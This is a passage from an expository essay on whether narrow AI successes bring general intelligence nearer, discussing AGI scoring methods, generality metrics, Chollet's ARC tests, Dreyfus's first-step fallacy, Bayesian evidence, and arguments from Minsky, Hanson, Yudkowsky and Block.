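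Hendrycks and colleagues avoid defining AGI by its economic value. They cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They point out that a narrow product could pass that test, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the theory specifies the ten abilities, but not how to adapt human tests to machines or how to weight and combine the results. These choices affect the total. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. They therefore recommend publishing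 the score for each ability.

They also warn that a strength can hide a weakness. A language model can appear to remember a long project because its users give it all the documents again each time. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

An ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with a family of averages:

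M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each out of 100. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores count for more. At p = 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting total for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one in the table.)

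The geometric mean rises most when the weakest abilities improve. Suppose GPT-5's general knowledge rose from 90 to 100. The ordinary average would gain one point, and the geometric mean would stay at about 16%. If its ability to store memories rose from 0 to 30 instead, the ordinary average would gain three points, but the geometric mean would rise to about 55%. Most narrow projects improve something machines already do well, so they barely raise the geometric mean.

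The exact figures deserve some suspicion, however. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using 1 out of 100 instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%. Fourati also points out that the 24% is fairly close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions got roughly 10% and 18%. But he uses a different benchmark for GPT-4, so the two matches don't give the figures much support.

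### Separating generality from capability

All of these scores mix up how much a system can do with how widely its abilities are spread. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure the two separately in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. On their definition, a system is fully general if it can do every kind of task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. A household assistant that could do a thousand easy things and nothing hard would be very general but not very capable.

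The method needs a way to rate difficulty, such as the size of a maze or the memory that a task requires. Let h be the difficulty and ψ(h) the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves. Then

- capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh
- spread S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- generality Γ = 1/S.

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of successes plotted against difficulty. A second quantity, M, is larger when more of those successes are on difficult tasks. If a system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, M equals Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. The spread is above zero if a system fails some easy tasks but solves harder ones.

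A hypothetical test covers five domains, which are arithmetic, cooking, chess, navigation and translation. Each domain has ten tasks, one at each level of difficulty, and each level covers one unit of h, so h runs from 0 to 10. System A solves all ten chess tasks and nothing else, while System B solves the two easiest tasks in every domain, so both solve 10 of the 50 tasks.

System A solves a fifth of the tasks at every difficulty, so ψ = 0.2 throughout. Its capability is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and M is 0.2 × 10²/2 = 10. The spread is √(20 − 4) = 4, which gives a generality of 0.25.

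System B solves everything up to h = 2 and nothing after that. Its capability is also 2, but M is only 2²/2 = 2. The spread is √(4 − 4) = 0, so its generality is infinite.

Now let engineers add domains to system A one at a time, each mastered completely:

| Domains mastered by A | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.90 | 0.20 |
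| 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | infinite |

Capability rises by 2 with each domain mastered. Generality falls with the second domain, stays level with the third, returns to its starting value with the fourth, and exceeds that value only with the last. This is because a system that has mastered a share c of the domains has a spread of 10 × √(c(1 − c)), which is largest when c is one half. The spread is therefore the same whether a system has mastered one domain in five or four in five.

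Some of that movement comes from the formula itself. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also offer a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that success does not depend on difficulty. System A scores 0 on that scale when it handles one to four domains. When it handles all five, it has no failures, so the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined. In both versions, A's score shows no lasting gain in generality before it handles all five domains.

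Learning a narrow skill can make a general system less general. If system B learns to solve the third level in chess alone, its capability rises from 2 to 2.2, but its generality drops from infinity to 2.5. If it learns the third level in all five domains, its capability rises to 3 and its generality stays infinite.

The result depends heavily on the choices of whoever writes the test. System A would be perfectly general on a test of only chess, as would a thermostat on a test of thermostat tasks. Someone must also judge whether a level-7 chess problem is as hard as a level-7 translation, and the metric is unreliable if that judgement is wrong.

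In real data, high capability does not always come with high generality. The paper compares 48 people with 12 programs at continuing series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet performed very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series built on such steps and failed easy ones built on other patterns. Among 496 people solving mazes, capability had almost no correlation with normalised generality (0.03). In a comparison of people, macaques and image-recognition programs, the correlation was 0.92, though the researchers suspect that the experiment's design produced it.

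### Learning what nobody prepared the machine for

The measures so far can all score a system by what it can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, argues that this is the wrong thing to look at, because engineers can give a machine any amount of skill at a task by building in the relevant knowledge or providing enormous amounts of practice. Skill gained in either way is little evidence of how the machine would cope with something new.

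People mistake a program's skill for intelligence because skill is a sign of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things too. A chess program, however, may have got its skill from its programmers. In Chollet's view, the intelligence in that case belongs to the process of building the program rather than to the program itself.

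François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His definition considers the scope of tasks, the knowledge built into the system, the experience it gets, and how much new situations differ from those it has met. Roughly, a system scores higher the more it can do beyond what it started with, and lower the more knowledge and practice it needed. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. A third program, whose author had typed in the winning strategy, would have the skill without having learned anything.

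Adding one more narrow skill does not in itself make a machine's intelligence more general. It could do so indirectly if it made other skills easier to learn, as reading does for a child, but learning when to brake a car is unlikely to help a machine learn French.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. A machine that could do every job a person can do, but had stopped learning, would score badly under Chollet's definition. Many people would still call it an AGI, at least until the jobs changed and it couldn't learn the new ones.

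Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object, to limit the advantage of extensive training or built-in knowledge.

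The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has replaced the puzzles as machines got better at solving them. By July 2026 the language model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version, according to the foundation's results. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.5% at release.

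Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both were for the same model on the same date, but they used different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, passes its actions back, and manages what it has in view during the game. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and the higher one from a harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming Astra was an AGI.

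Chollet's definition explains why the harness matters. If OpenAI's features help with any long task, it seems fair to count them as part of the system, and 99.9% describes it better. If they are specific to this kind of game, engineers supplied some of the skill. We cannot tell which is true from the two scores alone. The rise since March is open to a similar doubt, because companies can train their models on similar games, even though the foundation makes memorisation hard by not publishing the environments behind its verified scores.

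Even so, the 62.7% result is hard to explain by a collection of narrow skills, because each environment has different rules that the model has to discover. A chess program or a brake controller would have no way to start discovering them.

### Whether generality is worth wanting

Some researchers think that generality is the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. People are good at what their ancestors needed for survival, such as walking and seeing, and have trouble noticing what they are bad at. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who looks brilliant next to other people but whom an ordinary computer can beat easily. If the best human is poor at chess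 by any objective standard, they reason, it makes no sense to treat human ability as the model of generality.

Legg and Hutter had similarly considered the possibility in 2007 that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but Goertzel reports that AGI researchers already broadly agree that no real system can be general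 without limit. He expects every AGI to mix general and specialised abilities. A machine that could do most of the cognitive tasks people can do would be remarkable, whether or not "general" is the right word for it.

The argument that specialisation works better is stronger. A system that spreads limited computing power over many tasks has less for each, and training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a machine built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match the best specialist at either task.

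They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats all others on every problem. The theorem doesn't establish their conclusion, because it covers every conceivable problem, including an enormous number with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about have a lot in common, such as language, arithmetic and the behaviour of physical objects, so learning one can help with another. The authors concede that training on many tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can outperform broader ones, but it doesn't rule out a broader system doing better in the future.

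Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, and they say their definition is close to Chollet's. The goal is surprisingly broad for a paper that favours specialisation. Mastering one task does not raise a system's score on this measure, since a program that predicts proteins well does not learn its next skill any faster as a result.

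They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful enough to count, but they clearly think excellent specialists are worth building for their own sake. On that view, AlphaFold was worth building even if it is not a step toward anything else.

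## Whether success at narrow tasks shows that general intelligence is nearer

When a machine does something impressive, somebody usually calls it a first step toward general AI. Mitchell gives three examples. Admirers called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its question-answering system Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence".

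The claim that success at narrow tasks shows general intelligence is nearer could mean that less work now remains, or that the success is a sign AGI will arrive soon. Either could be true without the other.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that researchers who got a computer to do something new then treated everything that remained as a matter of technical skill. In effect, they assumed that whatever a computer could do at all, it could also do well. Bar-Hillel called this the "fallacy of the successful first step". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI research, quoted him in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972).

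Bar-Hillel was describing a gap within one task, like the years between a driverless car's first good demonstration and a service for the public. Dreyfus applied the idea to a much bigger jump, from success at one task to intelligence in general. In a definition from 2012 that Mitchell quotes, he described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". On that belief any improvement to a program counts as progress, however trivial. The reasoning needs three premises:

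1. *A limited success is a first step.* This sounds like a plain observation, but a success only shows that a program can do the task. Calling it a first step already assumes that there are further steps to take and somewhere for them to lead.
2. *The steps lie on a continuum.* Whatever solved the small problem must also help with larger and more varied ones. Some methods do this, while others work only because the problem was small.
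3. *The continuum ends at AI.* Even steady improvement can lead somewhere else. Chess programs improved for decades, and the result was extremely good chess programs.

One of Dreyfus's examples was STUDENT, a program Daniel Bobrow had completed by 1964 to solve algebra problems written in English. It split each sentence at cue words such as "times", "of" and "equals", replaced the pieces with variables, and tried to solve the resulting equations. If that failed, it split the sentences differently and tried again. The method worked because the pieces had to form equations with a solution, which ruled out many wrong readings, but ordinary conversation has no such check. STUDENT always treated "times" as an instruction to multiply, so it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies".

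Bobrow called the program a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. Dreyfus wrote that five years later nothing more sophisticated had followed. The program was possible because it was restricted to algebra, so extending it to the rest of English was a different problem. Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, had written that the narrow range of such programs did "not indicate lack of progress toward generality". That is a fair point, but it is not evidence that there had been progress.

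Decades later, Dreyfus saw the same reasoning in the case of Cog, a humanoid robot he discusses in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). The project began at MIT after Rodney Brooks had built simple robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, as ants do. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett hoped that Cog would speak, handle objects and explore. According to Dreyfus, it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett blamed a lack of graduate students and told Dreyfus that the project had made progress on every goal, but more slowly than expected. Dreyfus thought this assumed that human intelligence lies on a continuum with insect intelligence, and he answered with his brother Stuart's joke about the monkey in the tree. Brooks was less sure than Dennett and allowed that artificial systems might lack something essential that nobody yet understood.

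### Telling a tree from a rocket

Real first steps can look as feeble as the monkey's climb, which is easy to dismiss because everyone knows that trees don't reach the moon. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres. Many monkeys climb higher, so anyone who measured progress by height would have put the monkey ahead. Forty-three years later, liquid-fuelled rockets carried people to the moon. Goddard's rocket was a step towards that because it moved by throwing gas backwards, which works in empty space and on a much larger scale.

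*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument in a lighter form. It replaces the monkey with a climber on Mount Everest, who is closer to the moon but has done nothing that helps anyone get there. In the comments, one reader suggested narrow and general AI as a real example of the fallacy, and another joked that scaling up bottle rockets is a great way to go to space. A third noted that the summit would be an excellent launch site, apart from the trouble of getting a rocket up there. The comments also include a warning about the opposite mistake of attacking the real problem again and again without success, when work on neighbouring, apparently pointless problems would have made it manageable.

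Judging which comparison fits a given AI system requires some understanding of how it gets its results and whether the same method would still work on larger or messier problems, because impressive results alone can't settle the question.

Mitchell's own claim is fairly modest. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises it as the view that a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from everyday human intelligence, so advances in one may not apply to the other. The claim leaves room for some advances to carry over.

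GPT-3 is the weakest of Mitchell's examples for that reason. Deep Blue could only play chess, and its engineers would have had to build a different system to translate a sentence. GPT-3's users could type in a few English words with their French equivalents, add another English word, and get a translation. They could switch to a different task the same way, without retraining the model. GPT-3 did many of these tasks badly, and its range alone did not show that larger versions would become AGI. But it added more than another narrow skill, because it widened the range of tasks one machine could do.

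### Whether common sense is still in the way

Dreyfus expected narrow programs to get stuck because they lacked common sense. Minsky thought a few million facts about everyday objects would supply it. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which facts matter in a given situation, and that storing them was the easy part.

Minsky proposed handling this with "frames", descriptions of typical situations that list the facts normally relevant to them. A frame for a birthday party might include presents, cake and candles, but not the chemistry of wax. But the program has to identify the scene as a birthday party before it can select that frame. To do that, it needs another frame to determine which features of the scene are relevant, and so on without end. Dreyfus concluded that something was seriously wrong with the whole approach.

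Language models avoid this regress because nobody gives them a list of facts or frames. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and how much one word affects the prediction depends on the words around it. Current chatbots handle the sentence about going to the movies correctly. In the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5's largest gain over GPT-4 was in reasoning about new problems, and the ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 also suggest improvement at this.

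Part of the obstacle may remain. Dreyfus also wanted experience to change what a system treats as relevant the next time, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reported in February 2026 that AI systems still struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to perform tasks that need manual dexterity. Systems are changing so quickly that either finding could soon be out of date.

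Dreyfus's record as a forecaster is mixed. According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* (White, 2019), Dreyfus sorted problems in 1965 by whether the AI methods of the time could ever solve them. He considered simple games and theorem proving within reach, but chess and Go only partly so, because no program can work through every line of play. He considered problems that depend on context, such as metaphorical language, out of reach in principle. Machines have since beaten the best players at chess and Go, and they handle much language that depends on context.

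Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, had warned against this kind of pessimism in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm could work because he himself could not imagine how one would. Papert's complaint looks justified about language.

Still, language models came from neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, not from adding rules to STUDENT. Researchers had largely abandoned the approach that Dreyfus criticised. He was wrong about what computers could do, but right that STUDENT's success was a poor reason to expect more.

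### Whether "nearer" has a definite meaning

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that the distance to general intelligence, which arguments about steps assume exists, is well defined. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the linear model, in which machines move up a single scale from narrow AI to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence, which exceeds people at practically everything.

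Schneider offers the modern chatbot as a counterexample. She calls it a "savant system" because it far exceeds people at some tasks but fails at others that most adults find basic, such as counting. She uses "strict AGI" to mean a machine whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Chatbots would have to become worse at some things to meet that standard. If they keep improving, they might never go through a humanlike stage, and people who expect one as a warning of superintelligence could be caught off guard.

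A defender of the linear model can accept all of this and argue that hikers take different paths up a mountain, but each is three-quarters of the way up at some point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that intelligence has no well-defined summit and no three-quarters mark. Anyone can list kinds of task, weight them and calculate an overall score, but someone else can choose different but equally plausible weights and get a very different result.

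The invented scores below, out of 100, show how far this objection reaches.

| System | Language | Vision | Memory | Movement | Total with equal weights | Total with language at 10%, the rest at 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 27.5 | 14 |
| Older general system | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Newer general system | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 28.75 | 26.5 |

The specialist beats the older general system with equal weights and loses to it when language counts for less. Anyone who says which of the two is closer to human ability must defend a choice of weights, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about that pair. But the newer general system equals or beats the older one in every column, so no choice of weights can put the older system ahead. It makes sense to call the newer one more capable even though no single scale exists.

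GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a real pair of this kind, because GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed. How much nearer GPT-5 is to AGI depends on the weight given to each ability. If only long-term memory storage counted, the gain would be zero, and if only reasoning about new problems counted, it would be 70 points out of 100. So a claim that one system is nearer to AGI can have a definite meaning even when a claim that it is twice as near does not.

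Comparisons like this depend on how finely the tasks are divided. The newer system may match or beat the older one on all of ten broad abilities. If the comparison covers ten thousand specific tasks instead, the older system will probably do better on a few, and the result again depends on how the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do accept some comparisons that hold under nearly every weighting. They write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

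By this reasoning, a narrow skill counts as a little progress toward general intelligence. A system that learns to play chess and gets no worse at anything else is at least as capable as it was before. But once it plays as well as people do, getting better at chess doesn't count as further progress, because the system no longer falls short of human ability at the game.

A broader set of abilities also doesn't mean that less work remains. Suppose developers eventually build a general machine by training a new system from scratch, and it learns chess along with everything else. The earlier chess program would have saved them no work, even though both systems can play chess.

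### How much a success counts as evidence

A success that leaves the remaining work unchanged could still be a sign that AGI is coming soon. To judge how good a sign it is, one has to ask how likely the success would be if AGI were near and how likely it would be if AGI were not. Let N stand for "AGI will arrive within ten years" and E for the success. The likelihood ratio is

LR = P(E if N is true) / P(E if N is false).

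The odds on N after the success are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the success is no evidence either way. The probabilities below are invented, and both cases start with a 10% chance that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Success | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that AGI is near, after the success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
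| A program beats the world chess champion | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| A system does well at tasks that nobody prepared it for | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

A chess victory raises the odds that AGI is near only from 1/9, or 0.111, to about 0.117, a probability of 10.5%, because fast computers and a good search method would produce the victory whether or not AGI is near. Success at unfamiliar tasks raises the odds from 1/9 to 6/9, a probability of 40%, because few systems could manage those tasks if AGI were still a long way off.

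This also limits the first-step fallacy as an objection. Dreyfus was right that a narrow success does not prove that AGI is near, but a ratio of 1.06 is still slightly above 1, so the success is very weak evidence that it is.

With the same numbers, a defeat would have been stronger evidence than the victory was. If programs still could not beat the champion after decades of work, the ratio would be 5% divided by 10%, or 0.5, and the chance that AGI was near would fall from 10% to about 5%. A test that machines would probably pass whether or not AGI is near can still give useful information when they fail it.

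Weak signs can add up to stronger evidence if they are independent. Ten independent successes, each with the chess ratio, would raise the chance from 10% to about 16%. But most narrow devices are not independent. Cheap chips and experienced engineers explain the learning thermostat, the spam filter and the emergency brake alike. Once a few such products have appeared, the next one is to be expected whether or not AGI is near, so its ratio is practically 1.

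The stronger case depends on the tasks being unfamiliar. If developers had trained the system on similar tasks, it might have a 40% chance of succeeding even if AGI were far away. The ratio would drop from 6 to 1.5, and the chance that AGI is near would rise only to about 14%. The doubts about training and harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 matter because they affect how surprising the scores would be if AGI were still far away.

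A success can also be a step toward general intelligence without being a good sign that it is near. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Mitchell describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's neural networks, so it did contribute to later work. But a reader in 1958 who took it as a sign that machines with these abilities were close would have been badly wrong.

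### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

Someone in 1960 might have put the chance of a chess victory at 20% instead of 90% if AGI was not near. The ratio would then be 4.75, and the victory would raise the chance of AGI from 10% to about 35%. The mistake would have been natural, since chess is hard for people and good players seem clever.

The roboticist Hans Moravec explained in 1988 why this kind of guess goes wrong. He observed that computers could fairly easily do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving have evolved over about a billion years, whereas deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. People therefore see and walk without noticing how much their brains are doing, but they notice the effort of chess because their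 brains are not especially suited to it.

How hard a task feels, then, is a poor guide to how much computing it needs. Millhouse and colleagues note that people tend to think calculus is hard and riding a bicycle or appreciating a joke is easy. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades was much harder for AI, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Mitchell lists difficult mathematical problems among the things that have turned out to be relatively easy for machines, so a machine that solves them is not necessarily close to general intelligence.

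Moravec's list of hard and easy tasks has not stayed fixed. In 2021 Mitchell included carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots now do it routinely. It would therefore also be a mistake to rank tasks for machines by reversing their order of difficulty for humans. A machine's success at something every child can do might come from general intelligence or from an enormous number of examples, and we can only tell which by looking at how the machine did it.

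The names that researchers give to tests and programs make this harder. Mitchell discusses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a well-known test on which the best programs outscored the people hired to take it. Headlines then announced that computers were becoming better than humans at reading. But programs can often pass such tests by picking up statistical patterns in the questions, without being able to read in any broader sense, so success is quite likely even when general reading ability is far away. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested labeling the main part of a program "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" to see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood.

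Bobrow defined "understanding" in his program STUDENT to mean only that it accepted a restricted set of English sentences and answered questions about them. According to *What Computers Can't Do*, Minsky then told readers of *Scientific American* that the program "understands English".

Critics of AI can misread failures in a similar way. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition program give a wildly wrong answer, and some critics take such errors as proof that these programs have no real intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. A machine built very differently from a brain would probably make odd mistakes whether or not AGI was near, so one odd mistake has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Failure is stronger evidence when the machine lacks an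 ability that an AGI could hardly do without, such as learning a new job and still knowing how to do it the following week.

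## Whether many narrow systems add up to a general one

One narrow success may be poor evidence that AGI is near, but narrow systems could still be parts of it. If a general machine is just a large enough collection of specialised ones, then every automatic emergency brake and spam filter is a small part of one. This view has serious defenders.

### Minds made of small parts

Marvin Minsky gave the best-known account of this kind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described a mind as many "agents", each too simple to be intelligent by itself. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder only switches on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End checks whether the tower is high enough. Add in turn relies on Find, Get and Put. None of these agents has a concept of a tower. Minsky thought that intelligence comes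 from the great variety of such parts rather than from a single perfect principle.

According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the psychologist Howard Gardner held that humans are predisposed to specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanism for handling information. If human intelligence is a set of specialized abilities, a collection of specialized machines might match it.

Minsky's theory seems to favour the view that systems as simple as thermostats are building blocks of general intelligence, since an agent like Add is hardly cleverer than a thermostat. But he said that agents produce intelligence only when they are joined "in certain very special ways". He also gave great weight to what he called Papert's principle, after his colleague Seymour Papert, which holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from finding new ways to manage skills one already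 has. For example, a young child who watches someone pour water from a wide glass into a tall one will often say that there is now more water. On Minsky's account, an older child gets this right because she has gained an agent that manages what she already knew. It determines when she goes by the height of the water and when she goes by the fact that nobody added any.

A house full of automatic devices usually has nothing to coordinate them. Suppose it has a smoke alarm, an electronic door lock and a thermostat that controls a fan. During a fire, the alarm sounds, but the fan keeps blowing smoke from room to room and the door stays locked, even though every device is working as designed. To get a better result, somebody has to connect the devices with a rule for fires. Twenty devices form 190 pairs that might need such a connection, and buying another device doesn't supply any of the connections.

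### Accumulating tools and knowledge

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints a series of blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of AI, argued about how machine capability grows. They mainly disagreed about whether one small team, or one machine, could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. Hanson doubted it because he thought capability builds up from many modest contributions.

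Hanson's test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few groups have ever been so far ahead, yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

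Hanson thought much the same about knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to enter everyday facts into a machine by hand. Lenat believed machines learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He expected that once a machine had enough facts, it could read and go on learning by itself.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved only the visible part of thinking. A mouse makes it easier to move text around, but the user's brain still does nearly all the work of having ideas, through processes that nobody can observe from the inside and that the tools did not change. Yudkowsky particularly emphasized "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought it helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson replied that he was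 not sure he understood the idea.

Later events partly support both sides. Cyc collected millions of hand-written facts over several decades but never became able to educate itself. Language models gained far more knowledge from a single training method applied to enormous amounts of text, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on the underlying process. But they could learn new tasks from a few examples only after training on all that text, so Lenat and Hanson seem to have been right that a machine must know a great deal before it can learn quickly.

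### Situations that nobody listed

Yudkowsky had made fun of hand-entered knowledge a year earlier, in a parable called "Artificial Addition". Its engineers want to build a machine that can add, but they don't know how addition works. They enter sums one at a time, such as seven plus six is thirteen, and expect real addition to emerge once the machine has enough of them.

A machine that adds by looking up stored sums would need a million of them to cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, and it would still fail at 1,000 plus 1. Someone who understands addition needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying to add numbers of any length. Only those hundred sums are part of the solution, although each of the other 999,900 would also make the machine slightly better.

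Most tasks outside arithmetic have more than two inputs. Suppose a kitchen robot has to decide what to do with an object on the table, and ten features matter, including what the object is, how hot it is and who is standing nearby. If each feature can take five values independently of the others, the number of different situations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

Ten features with five possible values each produce 9,765,625 combinations. An engineer who wrote one rule a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 81 years to cover them all. An eleventh such feature would raise that to about 407 years.

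This is the worst case, in which every combination needs its own answer. The number of rules falls steeply if the features interact less:

| How the features affect the right action | Rules needed |
|---|---|
| Each feature matters separately | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Features matter in pairs | 45 × 25 = 1,125 |
| Every combination of all ten is different | 9,765,625 |

An emergency brake can work from one short formula because physics describes exactly how speed and distance combine. A program trained on examples can also find regularities that no engineer wrote down. So although the count shows that separate rules cannot cover the kitchen, it does not rule out every narrow system.

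A second difficulty, which training does not remove, is that somebody chose the ten features. If a guest leaves a hearing aid on the table and nobody thought of small valuable objects, the robot may sweep it into the bin. Goertzel expects a general system to cope with problems quite unlike those its creators had in mind. A collection of narrow systems fails at this just as a single one does. In the earlier five-domain test, the specialists became fully general when they covered the last domain, but only because somebody had limited the test to five domains.

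### A machine that looks everything up

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length, such as an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, so programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. To reply, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and types the next line.

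The machine Block imagined would talk as sensibly as its programmers about anything the other person brought up. He thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the people who wrote them.

The definitions of intelligence discussed earlier lead to different conclusions about this machine. Legg and Hutter count only results, so they would give the table full credit for its conversations. Chollet would give it almost none, because all of its skill was there from the start.

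Nobody could build Block's lookup table. By Claude Shannon's estimate, English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2²⁵⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 2,500 characters, or more than 10⁷⁵². The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that converses well on every subject must therefore produce its replies from something vastly smaller than the table, as a person adds large numbers without having memorized every sum. Block's example is a good reason to think that coverage and intelligence are different in principle, but a much weaker reason to dismiss wide coverage in an actual program, which could not have achieved it by looking everything up.

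### A service that develops other services

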